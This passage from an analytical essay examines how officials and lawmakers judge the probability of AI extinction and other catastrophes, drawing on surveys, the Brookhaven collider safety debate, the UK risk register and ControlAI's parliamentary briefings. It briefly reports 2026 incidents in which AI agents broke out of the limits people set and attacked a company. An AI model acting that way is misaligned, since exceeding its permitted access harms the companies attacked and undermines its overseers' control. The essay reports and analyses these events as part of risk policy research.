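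In a different part of the study, where people had to estimate probabilities themselves, using percentages made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. Friedman and colleagues think training might correct this. Until it does, it may be safer for officials to get numerical forecasts from specialists than to make their own.

Verbal probability scales are especially weak at describing dangers that are both unlikely and enormous. British intelligence assessments use a standard scale on which a "remote chance" means anything up to about 5%. A 1 in 20 chance of extinction and a 1 in 10,000 chance would therefore get the same label, although the expected loss from the first is 500 times as large. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood the scales used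 by official bodies, including UK Defence Intelligence, less well than scales based on evidence about how readers interpret the phrases. But even a better scale with seven or eight phrases cannot distinguish many levels below 5%.

Officials' estimates are often overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. If they had made every judgment with less certainty, 96% of them would have scored better. They were about as overconfident as online volunteers who took the same survey.

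The officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they tended to believe claims that turned out to be false. If the same habit applies to AI, the wording of a question could strongly affect officials' answers. An official might give too high a probability when asked whether AI will escape human control by 2050, and also when asked whether humans will keep control of it.

Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, so it may be fairly easy to correct. However, the survey measured quick personal judgments, and official forecasts can differ. Friedman notes that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. The difference may be due to procedures for checking and rewriting reports, although the Canadian analysts were also specialists working on their own region.

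### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies tested whether officials neglect the probability of a catastrophe, and apparently no other published experiment has. The Dutch study varied the number of people causing a nuisance, and Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser varied how they expressed a probability. A proper test would resemble Sunstein's arsenic experiment but use officials instead of law students.

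The claim that ministers neglect the probability of extinction therefore depends on two inferences. The first, that officials respond like the public on this task because they do so on others, is plausible. The second, that people react to extinction as they do to electric shocks or cancer, is doubtful if extinction arouses less emotion.

Familiarity with a danger may improve judgment of it. Viscusi and Gayer, in *Behavioral Public Choice*, cite a survey in which judges estimated the frequency of various causes of death more accurately than the public did, perhaps because they had handled so many accident cases. Officials who deal with floods or epidemics may gain the same advantage from experience, but no one can gain such experience with human extinction.

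### Institutions as a correction

Ministers rarely decide alone, so others might correct their errors before they become policy. Sunstein relies on this when he argues for giving specialists a larger role and making agencies compare costs with benefits. An analyst who has to write down a probability cannot easily ignore it, and a finance ministry will ask what else the money could buy.

*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) offers some of the best evidence for his view. The study compared how well legislators and a large sample of the public understood what policy proposals would cost the government. The legislators' initial beliefs were inaccurate and biased, and they were no better than the public at learning from expert research. But by the time they voted on bills, they seemed to base their decisions on accurate beliefs. The study attributes this to legislative procedures, since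 the legislators had no special skill at reasoning.

This is encouraging, but somebody can usually estimate the cost of a bill and defend the figure. Committees and briefings can then pass that estimate on to everyone who votes. A parliament could use the same procedures to inform its members accurately about how much experts disagree on AI extinction, but no procedure could give them an agreed probability.

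### How caution accumulates

Institutions can also turn individual biases into rules. Viscusi and Gayer argue that regulators have the same psychology as everyone else, and weaker reasons to overcome it because other people bear the consequences of their mistakes. Politicians bring the public's biases into policy by responding to voters. Sunstein accepts part of this argument, and Viscusi and Gayer quote him as writing that each individual bias has "an accompanying bias in the public sphere".

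Their main example is Superfund, the toxic waste programme that Congress created after Love Canal. To estimate the cancer risk at a site, the Environmental Protection Agency multiplies several quantities, such as the concentration of a chemical and how often people come into contact with it. It uses a cautiously high value for each. Suppose there are four independent quantities and the agency takes the 95th percentile of each, a value that the true figure has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The chance that all four true figures are that high is

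0.05⁴ = 0.00000625

or 1 in 160,000. Viscusi and Gayer treat this as the chance that the true risk is as high as the agency's estimate. That somewhat exaggerates their case, because the product can also be that large when one quantity is far above its cautious value and another is below it. If all four follow lognormal distributions with the same spread, a common assumption for such data, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. The final estimate is still far more cautious than the 5% margin used at each step would suggest.

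The same thing could happen in a government estimate of extinction risk. Suppose analysts break the danger into four steps: companies build AI far more capable than people, it pursues goals of its own, people fail to stop it, and everyone dies. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the total risk is about 6%. Raising each figure to 90% out of caution would make the total 66%, and lowering each to 10% would make it 1 in 10,000, even though each adjustment might look modest to the analyst making it.

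Superfund also neglects the number of victims at the institutional level. When the agency assesses a site, it can give a risk to one hypothetical future resident the same importance as a risk to a large existing population. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, heard a case in which the government wanted an unoccupied swamp cleaned up so thoroughly that children could safely eat the dirt.

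However, some of these rules may reflect values rather than bias. Congress can reasonably decide that nobody, including a future resident, should face more than a certain risk, even if protecting that person costs more than the expected loss justifies. Viscusi and Gayer assume that policymakers should use the average estimate of risk and compare costs with benefits. An official who rejects that standard is not necessarily biased.

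Viscusi and Gayer also find government too averse to uncertain risks, such as those of genetically modified food. People often prefer a known 2 in 1,000 chance of a defect to an even chance that the risk is 1 or 3 in 1,000, although the average is the same. If decision-makers can learn as they go, Viscusi and Gayer argue, they should favour the uncertain option, because they can keep it if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. This is good advice about a new drug when the patient can switch to another. It also supports trying AI systems whose failures people can correct, but not systems whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

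Most of their examples involve overreaction, and some are debatable. They suggest that Britain may have overreacted to mad cow disease by slaughtering cattle instead of testing them. But the same government had earlier been too relaxed about the disease. Ministers spent years telling people that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of cameras. The human form of the disease later killed more than 170 people in Britain.

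### The collider at Brookhaven

Agencies seem particularly likely to be too relaxed about dangers they create themselves. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) examines two American cases, including one that concerned a risk of ending the world.

In 1999 the US Department of Energy's Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a particle accelerator that would collide gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. Some physicists had speculated that such collisions might create a "strangelet", a particle of an unobserved form of matter. If strangelets existed, were stable and had a negative charge, one might convert the ordinary matter it touched until it consumed the Earth. Each condition seemed unlikely, and even the critics thought the chance of disaster was tiny.

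The laboratory's director asked four physicists to write a safety report. One of them, Robert Jaffe, called the question "absurd" and said the director had to take it seriously to protect the laboratory's reputation. The panel concluded that theory firmly excluded a disaster. Separately, it argued that particles from space have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, so the Moon should have been destroyed by now if similar collisions could create dangerous strangelets.

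The logic is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the Moon has experienced the equivalent of 10,000 complete runs of the accelerator, and each run has a probability p of causing a disaster. The Moon's chance of surviving is about

e^(−10,000p)

If p were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be less than 0.005%, so the Moon's survival is strong evidence against a risk that high. If p were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 37%, and its survival would be no great surprise. The argument can therefore put a ceiling of roughly 1 in 10,000 on the risk, but cannot show whether the true figure is 1 in 10,000 or zero. (Humans could have noticed a missing Moon, so its survival is better evidence than their own.)

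The panel wrote that this calculation left "a comfortable margin of error". Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that nobody should find a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 comfortable when the whole planet is at stake. The panel then lowered the ceiling to 1 in 100,000, deleted the word "comfortable" and said that it would not try to define an acceptable risk.

The Moon argument also relied on collisions involving iron, whose nucleus is less than a third as heavy as gold's, because gold is too rare in space to provide enough data. A second team, at the European laboratory CERN, announced that the accelerator would be safe for 500 million years, but it had calculated that the risk was at most 1 in 500 million a year. At that rate, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in 500 million years would be about 63%.

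The episode shows that eminent physicists could misstate the risk of destroying the planet when they wanted to reassure the public, but not that the accelerator was dangerous. The ceiling was not the panel's estimate of the risk, and the panel had theoretical reasons to think the true figure was far lower. Judge Richard Posner pointed out that every member of the panel either planned to work on the accelerator or wanted its results. According to Johnson, the laboratory later upgraded the machine and extended the programme without a new safety assessment.

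The contrast with Superfund is striking because both agencies were using upper limits. American regulators often act when there may be a 1 in a million chance of killing one person, but the laboratory's experts were initially comfortable with a possible 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Incentives explain this difference better than psychology alone, since both agencies employ scientists with similar training. The Environmental Protection Agency takes the blame if it misses a hazard that somebody else created, while cancelling the accelerator would have wasted a huge investment and disrupted many careers. A reluctance to abandon sunk costs, which Sheffer and colleagues found in politicians, would also have discouraged cancellation.

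Johnson's other case shows how a forecast can omit the most likely cause of failure. In 1999 NASA's Cassini spacecraft, carrying about 33 kilograms of plutonium, was due to fly past the Earth on its way to Saturn. NASA put the chance that it would burn up in the atmosphere at less than 1 in a million, partly because it gave software errors a probability of 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely. Weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used imperial instead of metric units. When an agency puts the chance of a disaster at one in a trillion, the chance that its analysis is wrong is usually much greater.

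Johnson wants courts to review such decisions, arguing that general-purpose judges have no stake in the experiment. Judges have been reluctant to do so, and in a 1987 case about nuclear tests, an appeals court called courts "ill-equipped" to evaluate officials' safety judgments. Another option is to separate promotion from regulation, as Congress did in 1974 when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving its research work to one agency and most regulation of commercial nuclear power to another.

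Britain set up its AI Security Institute inside the department that also promotes the AI industry, which creates a milder version of the same conflict. But the institute does not build the most advanced models, so it has less to lose by finding them dangerous. It also disclosed the incident in its own laboratory in August 2026, and its directors' letter to Burnham made little attempt to reassure. The pattern Johnson describes is a greater worry for a government that builds such systems itself or depends on them for its defences.

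### The National Risk Register

Governments also need a way to compare risks handled by different departments. The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, places each risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. Officials first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event, and then estimate how likely it is. For the 2023 edition, they estimated likelihood over the next two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and over the next five years for other risks.

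Experts' estimates of AI risk differ so much that they would fall across much of the grid. The table uses the 2023 bands. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and Hubinger's estimate has been converted from a ten-year period to a five-year one.

| Estimate | Chance over about five years | Likelihood level |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1 (below 0.2%) |
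| Median expert, rapid AI progress | 1% | 2 or 3 (the boundary is 1%) |
| Hubinger, extinction | More than 5% | 4 (5–25%) |

The impact scale has the opposite problem, because every estimate would fall at the same level. The highest level for deaths began at just over 1,000 in the UK, so the extinction of its 69 million people would share a level with an accident that killed 1,100. Suppose extinction had a 0.1% chance and the accident a 20% chance. The expected loss would be 69,000 British lives from extinction and 220 from the accident, yet the grid would rate the accident as the higher risk. Officials can look beyond the grid, but one who relied on it would treat all death tolls above 1,000 alike.

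If officials decide that extinction is too implausible to be a *reasonable* worst case, they will assess a smaller scenario, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, and never score extinction. This decision works like a threshold of concern that a group of civil servants applies to the whole government. It may still be sensible, since a register that included every imaginable disaster would be useless for planning.

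So far the government has not placed AI as a general danger on the risk grid. The 2023 edition called it a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge rather than a single event, and mentioned disinformation and lost competitiveness. The 2025 edition still scored acute risks, and the government published a separate analysis of chronic ones that July. Leaving AI unscored avoids false precision, but it also means that a minister cannot look up how loss of control compares with a pandemic, a comparison the 2023 extinction statement suggested.

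A place on the UK's risk register would not guarantee good preparation either. Pandemic influenza was near the top of the register for years before 2020, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, partly because planners relied too heavily on a single worst-case scenario. They had planned for a flu that would spread whatever the government did, and gave too little thought to stopping a different disease.

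When officials have too little evidence to place a risk on the grid, they can use breakeven analysis, which requires only a rough range of probabilities. According to Viscusi and Gayer, the US Department of Homeland Security often uses it for terrorism, and British officials could do the same for AI.

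## How officials judge AI extinction risk, and which explanation fits

Nobody has run an experiment to test whether officials neglect the probability of extinction. But researchers have asked hundreds of officials about AI's dangers in general, and a campaign group has described what British parliamentarians said when its staff warned them about extinction. This evidence helps narrow down the explanations, although it was not collected to detect bias.

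### A survey of national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Of these, 87% work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents include retired generals, former under secretaries, people who have served in the White House or Congress, and some academics and technical experts.

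They are not typical officials. IST invited 350 people through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and paid $150 for a completed survey. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, supported the project, so the questions and headlines deserve some scrutiny.

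| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more; most gave lower figures, typically 1% to 5% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents said below 1% |
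| Highest chance of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

Respondents gave the worst outcomes low probabilities. Most put extinction below 1%, even though that question covered a longer period than the others. If they had reacted only to how frightening an outcome was, they might have given the worst outcomes high probabilities. A campaigning funder would probably have preferred a higher estimate too. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was higher, at 5%, but that survey's question included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

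The 33% figure is harder to interpret, because "outside human control" could describe anything from an agent that briefly misbehaves to a system that nobody can ever stop. Only a system that nobody can ever stop fits the definition of loss of control given at the start. Someone who answered 33% to the question about control and 3% to the one about 10 million deaths would be giving an escape in the next decade at most a 1 in 11 chance of leading to such a catastrophe by 2050. In addition, 42 respondents answered a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had built and set up the system.

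People can easily lose these distinctions when they describe the results. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so at least half of them thought it probably would not. An official who heard only Tkeshelashvili's remark would be more alarmed than the typical respondent.

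### Risk above the acceptable limit

In its executive summary, IST calls it striking that 61% of respondents who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Only 56 people, about half the sample, gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put it in the same range and 39% put it lower. Respondents chose ranges instead of exact figures, so those who put the risk in the same range as their limit may think it is slightly below that limit. In the report's discussion, IST says that "most" respondents believe the risk exceeds their personal threshold, but only 45% of the 56 clearly said so.

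Even with a random sample of 56, the margin of error on 61% would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the true figure might not be a majority. The comparison also leaves out everyone who was too uncertain to name a limit, and they may think about risk differently.

A person can rationally believe that a danger exceeds what society should accept, as people do when they think their local dam is unsafe. An inconsistency would be more likely to appear in the policies respondents recommended. When the survey asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 32% leaned towards safety, 29% towards speed and 38% preferred a balanced approach. That is a mild response from a group in which many think the risk is already too high, though some may doubt that American caution would reduce a risk that China also creates. IST could check whether the respondents whose risk estimates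 exceeded their own limit were the ones who wanted more caution.

The answers also count against a threshold of concern at 1%, at least for some of the group. The 35% who set their limit below 1% must think that such small probabilities matter, since anyone who rounded them down to zero would have no reason to forbid them. (A limit on acceptable risk is also different from a priority. Members of the public who would make extinction the top priority only at 30% might still call 1% unacceptable.)

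### Concern before the summer's incidents

The survey opened on 30 April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that drew attention for its hacking ability. It closed on 15 July, just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disclosed their own incidents over the following three weeks.

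The respondents' concern therefore cannot have come from the summer's headlines. Like the British warnings of early 2026, it seems to contradict the simple version of the availability theory. But about 85% of the respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities as part of their jobs, and people who spend the week writing about how AI could go wrong already have examples in mind, whatever is in the news. Availability might then explain why specialists worry more than their colleagues, but so might the specialists' greater knowledge.

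Their ranking of threats is equally ambiguous. When asked for the top three threats to American national security from AI, 72% included hostile use of AI, such as for cyber or biological weapons, and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI. Hostile use is easier to picture because governments and criminals have attacked each other for centuries, but that history is also a good reason to expect more of it.

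Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, in the middle of IST's survey, so IST could compare the answers it already has from before and after that date. It could also survey the same people again. If respondents had learned something specific from the summer's incidents, their estimates for AI escaping control should have risen more than their estimates for chemical weapons. If vivid news had simply made them more nervous about AI, both estimates might have risen.

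But a second survey would need a better question about control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of the limits people had set for them and attacked a real company. On a loose reading of the question, AI had therefore already operated outside human control, so a sensible respondent could raise their answer from 33% to nearly 100% without becoming more worried about extinction.

### Limits that apply "regardless of the odds"

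In the foreword to the IST report, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner recall that in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether to go ahead. IST wanted to know what odds today's officials would accept for AI. The officials disagreed so widely that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest asking instead which actions should be off-limits "regardless of the odds".

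Taken literally, that phrase describes complete probability neglect, but it is the researchers' wording, and respondents supported fairly specific prohibitions. Of the respondents, 96% wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed giving AI autonomous control of nuclear command systems. Support was lower for banning autonomous cyber operations (67%), weapons that kill without human authorisation (56%) and the use of AI in mass surveillance (52%). If respondents had objected to anything frightening, they would probably have drawn fewer distinctions.

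Breakeven analysis shows why a fixed limit can be sensible when it costs little and the possible loss is enormous. Suppose that keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches had costs as bad as 100 deaths, perhaps because it slowed the response to an attack, and would prevent an accidental war that killed 100 million people. The rule would be worthwhile if the chance of that war were above

100 / 100,000,000 = 0.000001

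or 1 in a million. Officials who put the chance at 0.1% and officials who put it at 20% could all support the rule without resolving their disagreement. "Regardless of the odds" would then mean "at any odds that anyone here believes".

Officials under pressure also cannot get around fixed limits by lowering a risk estimate. A flat prohibition would have made it harder for the physicists at Brookhaven to persuade themselves to accept a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The nuclear limit has a practical justification as well, because an officer with a few minutes to react may be unable to check an AI system's recommendation. Of the 42 respondents who answered the questions on nuclear weapons, 62% put mistaken AI warnings or recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share included overreliance on AI when time is short.

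Supporters of a fixed limit should worry that the odds may come to favour the forbidden action. If tests showed that people were more likely than AI to start a nuclear war by mistake, a rule reserving the decision for humans would increase the danger it was meant to reduce. A supporter who had weighed the expected harms would reconsider. Another might keep the rule on the moral principle that a human must answer for the decision. A supporter who could give no reason except how terrible nuclear war would be is the most likely to be showing probability neglect.

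The case for fixed limits is weaker when a prohibition would sacrifice large benefits. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI without broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Suppose the ban would certainly prevent extinction but meant giving up medical and economic gains worth 80 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the expected lives saved would equal that loss if the chance of extinction were 1%. Most of IST's respondents put the chance below 1% and many other experts put it above, so they would have to argue about the odds before they could all support the ban. Evidence would also matter because the ban could end if scientists agreed that the technology was safe.

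### Local officials and members of Congress

IST's respondents know far more about AI than most politicians. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022, and 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In the two surveys combined, 52% said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

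Most of these officials (57%) also thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to study the subject.

Their views nonetheless changed a lot in a year. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Availability predicts a shift like this, since ChatGPT gave officials a concrete example of AI they could try themselves. But ChatGPT was also evidence that AI was advancing quickly, and a year of debate about its dangers followed. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. A negative view of AI's overall effect is also not an estimate of extinction risk, since an official might hold that view because they expect lost jobs and more surveillance.

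Party affected officials' policy preferences more than their expectations about AI. Democrats and Republicans had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans supported regulation in 2023. Inferring their beliefs about risk from their support for regulation would therefore exaggerate the difference in those beliefs. Party also did not fix Republicans' position on regulation, since their support had risen by 25 percentage points in a year.

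*What Washington Says About AGI* looks at national politicians, though its method is rougher. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) The author used one language model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members and identified roughly 20 who took AGI seriously.

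Officials who take AGI seriously disagree about what to fear. The published list describes seven of the 21 people on it as concerned mainly or only with losing a race against China. This group includes six of the ten Republicans on the list but only one of the other 11 members. The Republican representative Nancy Mace said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". This looks like worst-case reasoning, and Trump used a similar argument when he dismissed the risk of extinction. But a purely psychological habit doesn't easily explain why the two parties imagine different worst cases. Party loyalties and voters' concerns are a likelier explanation.

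Three of the members of Congress most concerned about AI safety have some technical background. Bill Foster applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning while in office. Their concern is unlikely to come from ignorance of the technology. This does not necessarily mean that learning about AI made them worried, since Beyer may have enrolled because he was already worried.

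The models' scores are noisy, and the author checked only some of the quotations. A reader who works in policy warned in the comments that politicians' statements can differ from their beliefs and their votes. The silence of 151 members is even less informative, because they may regard extinction as too unlikely to discuss, distrust the people warning about it, or have had no occasion to speak about AI.

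### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has talked to officials about extinction more directly than any of these researchers. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), by one of its policy advisers, describes briefings with members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80% to 85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI. One in three agreed to support the group's campaign statement publicly.

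The campaign is reporting on its own success. It met only parliamentarians who accepted an invitation, and it had no comparison group that received a different briefing. On extinction, the statement says only that scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority. It also says superintelligent AI would endanger national security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Like the 2023 statement, it gives no probability, so a signature reveals little about how likely a parliamentarian thinks extinction is.

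García Martínez found that parliamentarians' reactions depended heavily on who appeared to be making the claim. If she told them herself that AI could cause extinction, she expected them to ask how, and she lacked the authority to persuade them. So she showed them the 2023 statement and its signatories. They read down the list, and some remarked on names they recognised, such as Bill Gates. Relying on well-known experts is a reasonable shortcut for a politician with three to five staff, most of whom are busy with constituents. But it means that the same warning can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to its probability.

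Some parliamentarians suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replied by pointing to scientists with less to gain and to employees who had given up valuable shares to speak out. This should have helped if distrust of executives was the main obstacle. IST's respondents also complained about industry hype, and one accused companies of manipulating definitions of AGI to attract investment. Yet as a group they saw a substantial chance of AI escaping control. Officials can therefore distrust AI companies and still take the danger seriously.

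Other doubts were unrelated to the messenger. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. This is a belief about how likely the disaster is, and evidence about boards could change it. A staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". The staffer's reaction resembles the experiments in which people learned from a few harmless draws and then gave too little weight to a rare disaster. It also complicates the story about American local officials, who became gloomier about AI after ChatGPT's release, because the same product can also reassure officials.

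*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's sequel, reports that the campaign had over 100 supporters by February 2026. Staffers and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and parliamentarians found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so.

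This is much like an availability cascade. But as with the 2023 statement, the campaign may have revealed more concern than it created. We can't tell from the number of signatures how many people were already concerned but had kept quiet and how many were following the crowd.

García Martínez adds that deepfakes, particularly sexualised images, led some parliamentarians to question existing laws and ask to learn more. If she is right, a present harm drew their attention to extinction risk, although the images were little evidence of whether AI would escape human control. She also credits emails from constituents. But lgonza and a co-author, whose group works with ControlAI, estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum that more than 10,000 emails directly produced only five to ten of the 125 signatures collected by May 2026. On those figures, direct pressure from voters contributed little to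 the campaign's success.

By then, about 48.5% of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, up from one in three. A cascade could explain the rise, but so could the advisers' additional practice.

Few signatories have had to give up much for their position. A better sign of commitment is the amendment that Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help in March 2026. It has 11 co-sponsors from three parties and would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a situation with a "reasonable likelihood" of severe harm. Ministers would therefore at least have to consider probability before acting.

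Ministers hear from different people than backbenchers do. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted 314 meetings about AI involving ministers at Britain's technology department, with 8.7 industry voices for every voice from elsewhere. Meeting companies is part of a technology minister's job, and the count does not show what anyone said. But if a minister sounds less worried than a backbencher, the reason may be whom they meet and what they are responsible for, rather than how they think about risk.

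### Comparing the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different reaction when one feature of the warning changes and everything else stays the same.

| Explanation | The stated probability changes | An incident occurs | The messenger changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability neglect | Little reaction | Alarm rises if the incident is frightening | Little reaction, unless the new account is more vivid | No direct test; IST's respondents gave worse outcomes lower probabilities |
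| Threshold of concern | Reaction only if the number crosses the threshold | Reaction only if it lifts the estimate over the threshold | None, if the official accepts the same number | Could explain silence in Congress, but so could many other things |
| Availability | Little reaction | Concern jumps, then fades | Little reaction, unless the messenger offers a memorable example | Fits the timing of Burnham's warning; cannot explain earlier concern |
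| Worst-case reasoning | None while the outcome still counts as possible | Reaction if it reveals a worse outcome | None, if the worst outcome is the same | Fits some remarks about China |
| New evidence | Reaction if there is good support for the new number | Reaction depends on what the incident reveals | Reaction if the new messenger knows more | Fits the content of Burnham's proposals |
| Political incentives | Reaction if voters, party or allies care | Public statements follow publicity | Reaction if the messenger has political influence | Fits party differences over policy |
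| Distrust of the messenger | Little reaction to numbers from a distrusted source | Reaction if officials can verify it independently | Strong reaction | Fits ControlAI's account and some of Trump's remarks |

Probability neglect has the least support, possibly because nobody has looked for it properly. The available answers do not suggest that officials are so frightened of extinction that they ignore how likely it is. ControlAI's signatories are the most likely exception, since they endorsed a warning that gave no probability. But they may have been responding to the expertise of others who had signed the warning, or have thought regulation worthwhile at any plausible probability.

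The evidence for political incentives is stronger, but it mainly concerns what officials support. Local officials from different parties disagreed more about regulation than about what AI would do. Incentives can also discourage prevention, because American voters have rewarded politicians for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Incentives explain less well why an official would privately estimate a 33% chance of AI escaping control. IST kept its respondents' answers confidential, so they had little to gain politically from sounding worried or calm.

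Distrust fits the British briefings best, though García Martínez does not report giving similar parliamentarians the same warning with and without the famous names. New evidence and availability are hardest to separate for Burnham, who received the AI Security Institute's letter within days of the cyberattack. New evidence fits IST's respondents slightly better than availability does, because several said before the summer's incidents became public that their forecasts had shortened over recent months as AI became more capable.

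Officials can also have more than one of these habits. Suppose an official hears a 10% estimate from an AI company, thinks there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the company knows what it is talking about, and otherwise assumes no risk. The official's own estimate is then

0.05 × 10% = 0.5%

If the official also ignores anything below 1%, the warning has no effect. The same 10% figure from a scientist whom the official trusts half the time would give 5%, enough to cause concern. An observer would see only that the messenger mattered and miss the threshold. Raising the company's figure from 10% to 30% would also push the official's estimate over 1%, which distrust alone would not predict.

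ControlAI could use its own briefings to test some of these explanations against each other. Its advisers could show half of the parliamentarians Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and the other half the superforecasters' 0.38%. They would describe both simply as forecasts and disclose the rest afterwards. They could also randomize whether they present the list of famous signatories. Counting how many parliamentarians sign would be a crude measure, because with 70 in each group and about a third signing, the study could reliably detect only a difference of 20 to 25 percentage points. Asking how much public money each would spend on reducing the risk might reveal smaller differences, and would give parliamentarians a reason to take the number seriously.
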